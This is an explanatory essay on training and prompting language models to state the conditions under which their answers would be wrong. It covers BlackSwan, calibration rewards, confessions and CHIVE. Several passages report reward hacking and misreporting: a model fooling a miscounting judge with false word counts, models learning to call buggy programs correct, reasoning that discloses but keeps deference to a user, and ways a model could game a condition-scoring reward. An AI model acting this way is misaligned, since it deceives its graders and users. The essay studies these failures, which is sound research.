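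A model's stated reaction to a fact can also change between conversations. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts contradict each other, since anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. Such contradictions are common when models answer related questions separately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests for contradictions across conversations and within a single one, and treats consistency within one conversation as the easier standard. If the owner asks in one conversation what would change the advice and reports the facts in another, the model may not react the way it first stated.

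Forecasters that are consistent in this way also tend to be more accurate. One check in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested whether forecasters' probabilities of the form "B, if A happens" agreed with their other probabilities. Results on this check correlated above 0.9 with forecasting performance. Researchers can run such checks without waiting for outcomes, and a model that fails them is probably a poor source of stated conditions. But passing them doesn't make a forecast right, because thirty forecasts about Frontier could be consistent and still rest on the same false belief about its cash.

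## Does listing and testing ways to be wrong prevent errors?

A list of failure conditions can prevent errors even if most of the conditions turn out not to hold, as long as someone checks them before acting. A condition that doesn't hold then costs only the time it takes to rule it out. Checking is worthwhile when

chance that the condition holds × loss avoided by finding out > cost of the check

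Suppose there is a 2% chance that the design studio's lease forbids subletting, signing such a lease would cost the owner £20,000, and checking for the clause takes £50 worth of time. The check avoids an average loss of £400, so it is worth doing even though it will find nothing 98% of the time.

In BlackSwan, a procedure from Oh and colleagues, an AI agent lists and tests ways its next action could be wrong. For every change it makes, the agent first predicts what the change will achieve, then lists up to five suspicions.

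### One action from start to finish

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. Suppose the bill was £120 and the invitation lists the user and three friends, one of whom cancelled by message. BlackSwan would work roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts a request for £30 from each of the three friends but doesn't send it.
2. It predicts the effect, which is that everyone who attended will have paid an equal share.
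3. It lists ways this could be wrong. Someone on the invitation may not have come, the user may already have asked for the money, or the payment service may fail.
4. It reads the user's messages and payment history. The messages confirm that one friend cancelled, and the history shows no earlier request. The agent can't tell whether the payment service will fail without sending the request, so it defers that suspicion.
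5. With one suspicion confirmed, the agent drafts a new request for £40 from each of the two friends who came, and checks that draft in the same way.

An agent that looked only for evidence supporting its draft could confirm the total on the bill and the names on the invitation, yet still charge the friend who was invited but stayed home.

In one test, the user wanted to switch off the alarms for meetings that colleagues had cancelled by email. The agent searched for "cancel meeting", found two emails, and drafted a change to two alarms. It suspected three problems with the draft, one of which was that someone had cancelled in different words. A new search found an email titled "Skip this time?", and the agent switched off a third alarm. The other two suspicions were wrong but did no harm.

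*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival method that also reads the environment before each change. The method checks whether the conditions that support the action hold, and approves the action if it can't decide. On the alarm task, it searched for "cancel", found the same two meetings, and approved the action.

### Results and costs

AppWorld, the main test, simulates nine everyday apps, such as email, shopping and payments. Automatic checks then establish whether the agent made the right changes and no others. These are the shares of the 417 hardest tasks that agents based on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B completed, with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"):

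| Method | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| No checks before acting | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Advice learned from earlier tasks | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD, as rerun by Oh and colleagues | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| BlackSwan | 84.7% | 81.5% |

The best published result for a rival method with thinking on was ACCORD's own figure of 69.8%, 14.9 percentage points below BlackSwan. The gap depends partly on how many worked examples the agents are given. Those in the table had one, and ACCORD reached 71.9% when Oh and colleagues gave it three.

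Gains varied between models. BlackSwan raised the completion rate from 12.2% to 27.6% for the small Qwen3-4B and from 53.0% to 73.9% for MiniMax M2.7. GLM-5.3-Flash, the strongest model tested, rose only from 77.5% without checks to 83.5% with them. A leading model could benefit even less.

With thinking on, BlackSwan's checks raised the cost of a hard task from about $0.05 to about $0.45, a 9.4-fold increase. Over 100 tasks, the agent's owner would pay an extra $40 for 26 more completed tasks, or about $1.50 each. That is cheap for an agent that sends payments, but perhaps not for one that sets alarms.

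Testing a draft can't directly reveal a required change that the agent left out. BlackSwan therefore has the agent check for unfinished parts before it ends a task. BlackSwan still missed 16.1 required changes per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD.

### Why the list comes before the tests

Oh and colleagues also varied two parts of the procedure, with the agent's thinking turned off. The agent asked either how its action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right. It either wrote a fixed list of concerns before testing or formed them as it went along.

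| Question | List fixed before testing | Concerns formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for ways to be wrong made almost no difference unless the agent finalized its list before testing. An agent that lists and tests at the same time can choose to raise only concerns it expects to dismiss. However, the versions without a finalized list had no written list, so some of the 8.9-point gap may come from writing the suspicions down. A version in which the agent wrote a list but could revise it during testing would separate the two effects.

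There is also a statistical reason to fix the list. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, had agents test scientific claims, such as that a certain gene regulates an immune signal, with a series of experiments on existing data. Each experiment gives a p-value, p, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect. The method converts it into a score,

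e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1,

and multiplies the scores together. If there is no effect, each score averages at most 1, so the product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, the point at which the method accepts the claim.

This guarantee fails if the agent sees the data before choosing the experiment. If 20 independent comparisons have no real effect, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and an agent that had seen the data could choose that one. The agent that designs the experiments therefore sees only descriptions of the data, such as column names.

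A properly chosen test can still be irrelevant to the claim. When Huang and colleagues removed a step that discarded experiments with little relevance, the false positive rate on one set of claims rose from 8.2% to 34.0%. BlackSwan has a similar safeguard that requires the agent to tie each suspicion about a draft to a specific part of the code it is about to run.

### Listing without testing

Criticism alone can make an agent worse. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini criticise and revise each drafted action without looking anything up. Its completion rate on the hard AppWorld tasks fell from 42.0% to 40.1%, and its success rate in a simulated household fell from 70.6% to 62.4%. The model often made wrong assumptions about the environment and then confidently rejected actions because of them.

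Telling the agent to explore the apps first and inspect their contents instead of guessing raised its AppWorld rate from 42.0% to 60.4%. Adding ACCORD's separate checker raised it to 62.6%. So most of the gain on these tasks came from reading more, without any list of possible errors.

Forecasting offers a cleaner test of listing, because a model can name sources of doubt without being able to investigate them. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared dozens of prompts on 100 questions about events in late 2024. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had average Brier scores of about 0.21. A negative change means that the forecasts improved:

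| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| List missing information, possible flaws in reasoning and unexpected events | −0.005 |
| Imagine that the event happened, then that it didn't, and explain each | −0.008 |
| Review the reasoning for errors | −0.004 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| Name two or three statements that would shift the forecast if true, and give new odds for each | +0.023 |

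Only the last change had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis, and it made forecasts worse. That instruction comes closest to asking models to state the conditions under which they would be wrong, but it also made them switch between odds and percentages, which may have caused mistakes. In a simpler analysis, forecasts worsened by 0.016, which was not significant after correction for the number of prompts tested. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

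Listing doubts barely changed the forecasts, but this doesn't show that the doubts were poor, because Schoenegger and colleagues scored only the forecasts. A model could correctly name the condition that the outcome depends on and still leave its forecast at 60%, because it has no way to find out whether that condition holds.

An agent can benefit from warnings it hasn't tested if they are based on earlier runs with known outcomes. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a second model on an agent's successful and failed runs, then had it warn the agent when a planned action seemed likely to fail. With the warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 54.6% to 78.9% on simulated science tasks and from 72.7% to 80.4% on web tasks.

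### Recognising a flaw only when asked

An agent can also fail to use information it already has. In 10 of 30 failed AppWorld runs that Jiang and colleagues examined, the agent had already seen the decisive fact. In another 11, the agent had never looked it up.

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with flawed science questions. In one question, there are 543 club cards in some decks, Jake has taken 561 of them and returned 111, and the model has to work out how many are now in the deck. GPT-4 answered 93. When asked whether the question had a problem, it pointed out that Jake couldn't hold more cards than there were.

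Four older models recognised 75–95% of the flawed questions when asked directly whether something was wrong. When asked only to answer the questions, they pointed out the flaw in 10–35% of them. Inviting the models to mention any problem that prevented an answer raised this to 25–49%.

Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of GPT-4's responses in which it had recognised the flaw but answered anyway. In about 35% of the pairs, GPT-4 did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible, and in about 25% it answered only the part that made sense.

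Every question in the test had a flaw, so a model that always replied "yes, there is a problem" would have scored 100%. The direct question may therefore also produce many false alarms. BlackSwan filters out false alarms by using a separate request to draw out suspicions, then testing them and discarding the wrong ones. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease can make the same separate request, but has to test the suspicions themselves.

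### Useful lists and predictive lists

BlackSwan's higher success rate shows that some of its suspicions were useful, but it doesn't show that its lists as a whole predict errors. One good suspicion can be enough for a task to succeed, even if the other four are wrong. Oh and colleagues report that the agent rejected 54.4% of the drafts it checked, but they don't report what share of individual suspicions it confirmed. That share could be as low as 11% (54.4% ÷ 5), if every draft had five suspicions and the agent confirmed only one for each draft it rejected.

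A confirmed suspicion does not prove that the draft would have failed, because the agent judges its own suspicions. Researchers could check this by running the rejected drafts in copies of the environment and counting how many spoiled the task.

The lists may also help just by making the agent read more. On tasks it completed, BlackSwan made 0.76 new reads per check, compared with ACCORD's 0.33. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, its checks never read from the app where the error was, compared with 11.3% of BlackSwan's.

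A test using lists written for other tasks in the same apps would show how much of the gain comes from extra reading. The version that listed what must be true is a partial control, and its result of 76.0% suggests that the list's content matters somewhat.

At the last action of each task, BlackSwan objected far more often to tasks that failed than to tasks that succeeded, which is the best evidence that the suspicions are predictive. ACCORD objected in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones, so its objections didn't predict failure. The comparison doesn't control for difficulty, so BlackSwan's objections might partly reflect which tasks were hard.

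### Checks that advice lacks

The agent in AppWorld can check most suspicions immediately because the facts are already in the apps. Reading them has no side effects, and all the checks on a hard task cost about 40 cents. Advice about a lease can rarely be checked this way. The owner can read the contract in half an hour, but the landlord's latest accounts may be a year old, and nobody can look up whether the studio will still need eight desks in year four.

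BlackSwan would defer that last suspicion and go ahead. This is reasonable when the suspicion is that a payment service might fail, but when the task is giving advice, the conditions that nobody can check yet may be the most serious ones.

An agent can investigate five suspicions before every change and reject half of its drafts, but an owner who had to do the same would soon stop reading the lists. Unclear requests make this worse because, as Oh and colleagues note, BlackSwan may repeatedly raise the same unresolved issue when an instruction has several reasonable meanings. They suggest passing the issue to the user.

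The owner can still copy much of the procedure. They can ask the model for the list before showing it the lease, keep the list unchanged, and then have the model quote the clause that settles each item. This makes the redevelopment clause almost as easy to check as an email in AppWorld. The owner can't test how many desks the studio will need in year four but can negotiate a break clause, which would let the studio leave early if it shrinks.

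## What does training reward, and can it reward accurate conditions?

An agent running BlackSwan lists ways it could be wrong because the procedure requires it. Without such a procedure, whether a chatbot does this depends on its training. Much of this training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training program makes responses like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The grader may score only the final answer, judge how good the whole text seems, or wait for the outcome and check whether the model's stated doubts were accurate. These grading methods differ in whether they reward naming a failure condition, and why.

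### When only the final answer counts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading teaches models to guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is 30% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.3 if it gives that answer and zero if it says "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way.

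They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. (The paper prints two, but its formula gives three.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 30% sure expects −1.8 and should say that it doesn't know.

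This argument is about whether to answer at all. A model that states a condition for being wrong doesn't face that choice, because it can recommend signing the lease and mention the redevelopment clause in the same response. If the grader reads only the recommendation, the condition doesn't affect the score.

A model's statements can change a lot during training if the reward doesn't depend on them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned from examples to admit when an attempt failed, but the reward depended only on solving the puzzle. Across 20 training runs with different random seeds, the resulting models solved 34–49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

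In six runs, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data the same and changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which altered the rounding errors. Admissions still ranged from 19% to 85%. Training didn't consistently suppress them, since ten of the 20 original runs ended above the starting rate and ten below. But a developer who checked only how many puzzles a model solved couldn't have told whether its admission rate was high or low.

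Answer-only grading can also penalise a warning by accident. Reinforcement learning usually gives every word of a response the same reward or penalty, so an admission of failure, which appears only in failed responses, is penalised along with the failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from that penalty raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average, though later experiments didn't show that it made the runs more alike. Stated conditions could be penalised in the same way if a model adds them mainly to its least reliable answers. The better the conditions track errors, the more they would be penalised.

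Models' statements sometimes become more accurate even when training doesn't reward them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make choices on behalf of 100 characters with randomly generated preferences, but never practised describing those preferences. A model with 32 billion parameters still came to describe them well, with a faithfulness score of 0.83, while smaller models did not. However, the preferences were simple and stable, and a model's reasons for favouring a lease may not be.

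### When raters judge the text

Developers also train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters compare responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Raters don't wait five years to see how a lease turned out, so the reward for a stated condition depends on how good it seems when they read it.

In early experiments, both human raters and a reward model disfavored expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words of certainty 0.82, and statements with hedges −1.86. In the human preference data used to train such models, raters also disliked hedges, but they did not favor words of certainty, which were slightly more common in the responses they rejected. Chatbots trained on preferences used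 more words of certainty than hedges, whereas models without that training used more hedges.

Many developers now use language models as judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that words of doubt and certainty swayed all five judges it tested, although more capable judges were generally swayed less. The study is old by the field's standards, and current reward models may treat hedges better.

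General disclaimers may have little effect on users. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice, some with a notice such as "This is general information, not financial advice." Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and moving the notice or printing it in bold had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. One respondent trusted the AI more because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. The evidence is weak because the question about influence can't have measured it very well. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most influential version.

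*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when the explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

None of these experiments used a specific condition that the reader could check. A rater might well prefer "if the landlord can end the lease early" to "if market conditions change", but a rater who hasn't seen the lease can only judge which sounds more sensible. A model can learn to write conditions that sound sensible without learning which leases fail.

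### Scoring the model's confidence

If the developer knows the outcome, accurate doubt can earn a reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. The reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating its true probability. If that probability is p, the expected reward for honesty is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

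Not every proper scoring rule has that second property. Suppose the developer replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A model that has a 30% chance of being right, and says so, then has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. It would do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns zero. With the Brier score, the expected reward for the honest 30% answer is 0.09, and the deliberately wrong answer still earns zero.

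Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 trivia questions, from many of which they had removed some of the passages needed to answer. They compared it with a model that earned rewards only for right answers. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Measure | Rewarded for right answers | Rewarded for calibration too |
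|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, same kind | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other question sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

When the model was rewarded only for right answers, its confidence was useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The extra reward fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy, and some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward, along with the confidence a model states while it is still reasoning.

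A model can also be trained to express doubt without checking whether its answers are correct. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and measured what share of the other samples each answer was compatible with. They then added a phrase to each answer to match that share, such as "likely" for 55–70%, and trained the model on the results. On the scale that *MetaFaith* uses, where 0.5 means that a model's wording is unrelated to its consistency, training raised the score of a model with 13 billion parameters from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

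After this training, a model may reply that it is "unlikely" that a certain person directed a film, and still name that person. The hedge reflects how much the model's answers vary, so the model says "it is certain" about a mistake it makes in all ten samples. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does use whether answers are right or wrong. Its program estimates how confident a finished response sounds, corrects that estimate using the model's past accuracy, and has another model rewrite the hedges to match. This improved calibration by up to 58%, but it did not train the model that wrote the answer.

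### Scoring a condition

All these methods train the model to express how much doubt it has, and none trains it to name what the doubt depends on. The scheme below is a construction that extends the reward used by Damani and colleagues to cover conditions. The model gives:

1. an answer;
2. a condition, such as "the landlord can end the lease early";
3. the probability that the answer is wrong if the condition holds;
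4. the probability that the answer is wrong if it does not.

A judge establishes whether the condition held. The Brier score then applies to whichever of the two probabilities matches, and the other is ignored.

Honesty is still the best policy. Take the earlier example of 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. The condition holds for 200 answers, and 45% of those are wrong, compared with 26.25% of the rest. If the model states a probability s for the cases where the condition holds, its expected penalty in those cases is

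0.45 × (1 − s)² + 0.55 × s² = (s − 0.45)² + 0.2475

which is smallest when s is 45%. The same reasoning applies to the other probability.

But the reward for finding this condition is tiny. As in the earlier calculation, using it instead of stating 30% every time lowers the average penalty by only about 0.0056. The reason is that the gain depends on the square of the difference between the two error rates:

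gain = share where it holds × share where it doesn't × (difference in error rates)²

= 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1875² ≈ 0.0056

Squaring a modest difference makes it very small, and the gain is even smaller when the condition rarely holds. Under the combined reward, a model could gain as much by answering four more questions out of 1,000 correctly.

The model could also easily lose the gain. If it overstates or understates the 45% by more than about 17 percentage points, it does worse than if it had never mentioned the condition. Early in training, when its estimates are poor, its safest course is to name any condition and state 30% both times. Training can still overcome this, because it can use far more cases than an ordinary study and a small average advantage adds up. But the developer would need a great many answers with known outcomes. Five-year leases won't supply them, though software tests,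 database queries and forecasts that resolve within weeks might.

### How a model could exploit the choice of condition

The model chooses its own condition, so it will tend to choose whichever one scores best. "If this turns out to be a bad deal", with probabilities of 100% and 0%, would gain 0.21, about 37 times as much as the genuine condition. The developer therefore has to accept only conditions that someone could check before signing. If a condition can't be resolved, the model should get the score it would have had with no condition, because a penalty of zero is the best possible result and would reward unresolvable conditions.

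A model can exaggerate the chance of failure under a rare condition with little risk of a penalty. For example, it can state a 99% chance of failure if an earthquake damages the building, but the judge will almost never score that number. Including the condition has almost no effect on the model's reward, so training wouldn't remove it.

The scheme can also distort the answer. Suppose the studio owner asks which of two offices to take. The first has a 70% chance of working out, and nobody can learn any more before signing. The second will work out if its lease has no redevelopment clause and fail if it has one, and the chances are even. The expected rewards are:

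- first office, with no useful condition: 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49
- second office, with the clause as its condition: 0.50 − 0 = 0.50

The model gets slightly more reward for recommending the office that is more likely to fail. This couldn't happen with a single confidence number, because the expected reward would always rise with the chance of being right. When the model picks the condition, this no longer holds, because it can favour answers whose errors are easy to foresee.

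The second recommendation is better for an owner who reads leases. They can take the second office if there is no clause and the first if there is, which works out 85% of the time if the first office's prospects don't depend on the clause. For an owner who signs without reading, it works out 50% of the time. The reward suits owners who check the lease, but a developer can't assume that users will check. One remedy is to settle the answer first, grade it only on whether it is right, and reward the condition separately.

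### Rewarding a separate report

OpenAI has tried rewarding admissions of failure separately from the response itself. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a model completes a task and then writes a "confession" listing what the response should have achieved and whether it did. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it reduces the reward for the original response.

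The argument is that an honest confession is usually easier than a second deception. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick earns more reward on average. The model might also fool the confession's grader half the time by denying the trick. But if it can point to the trick and that grader confirms it more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

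In one experiment, a model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the responses, but the model's confessions, graded by the same judge, became more accurate until they were nearly always right. Once a confession points out that a sentence has the wrong number of words, even a poor judge can check it.

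That advantage shrinks when the model doesn't realise it has failed. Barak and colleagues report that confessions miss more failures caused by confusion than failures the model intended, and confusion is the main worry for someone asking about a lease. A model may also answer every question in the form honestly and still leave out a problem the form doesn't ask about. Confessions do have a section for uncertainties and judgement calls, where a model could list a condition such as the redevelopment clause, but the published results concern bad behaviour that has already happened.

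Training a model to be honest about its answers can also make it more open about other things. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it was asked whether its last answer was true and replied honestly. It then became much more willing to disclose other things it had been told to conceal. To state a good condition for being wrong, however, a model must also have noticed the problem.

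The size of the reward matters too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether short Python programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker could confirm, or it could answer "correct", which earned a fixed payment without any check. Such an input is a failure condition for the program, and a very precise one. If the payment for "correct" is b, the payment for a confirmed failure is r, and the model finds a genuine failure in a share p of its attempts, then on a buggy program honesty pays better when

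p × r > b

One of the models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so the reward for a confirmed failure had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". In every setting tested, models trained above that threshold kept reporting bugs. Most of those trained well below it learned to call everything correct.

Rewards far above the threshold caused the opposite problem. When p × r was three times b, two models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct. These false alarms earned no reward, because no input makes a correct program fail. But training that makes a model more likely to call faulty programs "buggy" also makes it more likely to say the same of correct ones. A developer who generously rewards every correct warning should likewise expect too many warnings.

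Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether the check itself matters. On logic puzzles with the same structure, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so both rewards were worth the same at the start. Slightly below the threshold, all four models trained with the checker recovered from an early slump and ended with 68–85% honest verdicts, whereas all those trained with the lottery collapsed. The checker rewarded models for getting better at proving their verdicts, and as they improved, honesty became the more rewarding option. In some of the collapsed models, a simple formula could still recover the right verdict from their internal activity, so they had stopped reporting something they still represented.

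### Training a model to reveal what its answer depends on

A developer who only wants faithful conditions doesn't need outcomes, because rerunning the model on a changed input shows what its answer depends on. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this into a reward for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers:

1. They ran the model on a question with a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, and again without the hint.
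2. A second model read the reasoning from the first run and predicted the answer from the second.
3. If the prediction was right, the reasoning counted as faithful. If it was wrong, the original model rewrote its reasoning to state whether the hint had influenced it.
4. They trained the model towards the faithful versions and away from the unfaithful ones, and repeated the process.

On one set of logic questions, training raised the share of influenced answers that the second model caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. A score that combines caught cases and false alarms was 25 to 35 points higher after training than with the best prompt alone.

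In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and says they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still concluded that it wasn't wrong. Its explanation was now faithful because it disclosed the deference to the user, but training hadn't reduced that deference, and the verdict contradicted the model's own reasoning.

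The benefit was much smaller without planted hints. When the second question was an ordinary variation on the first, such as "least" instead of "most", predictions improved by about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. Training on one kind of variation didn't help with the other.

The combined score also improved less for hints against an answer. It rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts suspect that models handle negation badly. If this weakness extends beyond planted notes, it matters for failure conditions, which are by definition facts that count against the answer.

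### CHIVE

Planted hints are convenient because the researcher knows what to look for. In real conversations, nobody knows in advance what an answer depends on. Karvonen and colleagues, whose test of privileged access came up earlier, built a system called CHIVE to find out. It works in four steps:

1. It gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
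2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out something unexpected.
3. The second model runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than "max" and then adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described each step correctly and then concluded that the range was 2 to 9. CHIVE's experiments show why:

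| Change to the prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Both parameters renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |

The names "max" and "min" suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma followed the names instead of its own arithmetic. "My description is wrong if the parameter names suggest limits" would have been a good condition to state, because it names what the answer depends on, predicts the error, and can be checked quickly by a programmer. Gemma didn't state it. A stronger model found it by experiment, in an investigation of a kind that typically costs one or two dollars.

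Each experiment also provides a yes-or-no training question about whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discard everything in between, such as the change to "upper" and "lower", which moved the rate by 30 points. Renaming both parameters is a yes, while adding the comment or removing the rest of the script is a no. The questions with the answer no are still hard, because the investigating model picked each of those edits as one that might change the behaviour.

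Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions about its own behaviour, and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both became much better at answering questions from new investigations, including ones based on a different source of prompts. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of the score for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training.

The skill also carried over to planted hints, which were not in the training data. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model never predicted a change before training, and afterwards did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. It had become better at ranking the cases but still predicted a change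 far too rarely.

These questions specify the edit, but someone who asks for failure conditions needs the model to come up with them, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open explanations. Each training example was a full report listing the causes of a behaviour, the edits that confirmed each cause, and the suspected causes that experiments had ruled out. With planted hints, the larger model's accuracy at saying whether the hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus at 64%, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve.

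On new investigations, five other models tried to predict the effects of edits, with and without the explanations. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of them. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest predictors and made the strongest ones worse. The trained models had learned to write confident reports about the effects of specific edits, and many of the effects they described were wrong. These reports led strong predictors to wrong answers in cases they would have judged correctly from the conversation alone.

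A model trained on good examples of stated conditions may learn the style of a good condition faster than it learns which conditions are true. This is a risk because a specific falsehood is more persuasive than a vague one. For now, the yes-or-no results support asking the model about particular conditions instead. The studio owner can get suggestions from a checklist or a solicitor and ask about each one, for example, "Would your advice change if the landlord could end the lease early?" Better still, they can add the clause to the original question in a new conversation and see whether the advice changes.

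CHIVE measures changes in a model's behaviour, and only some of those changes are errors. But in cases like randomNum, where the edit doesn't change the correct answer and anyone can check that answer, the same experiments show when the model is wrong. A developer could select those cases and train the model to predict which edits would correct its mistake. This would reward predictive conditions without waiting years for an outcome, at least in fields where a program can check the answer.
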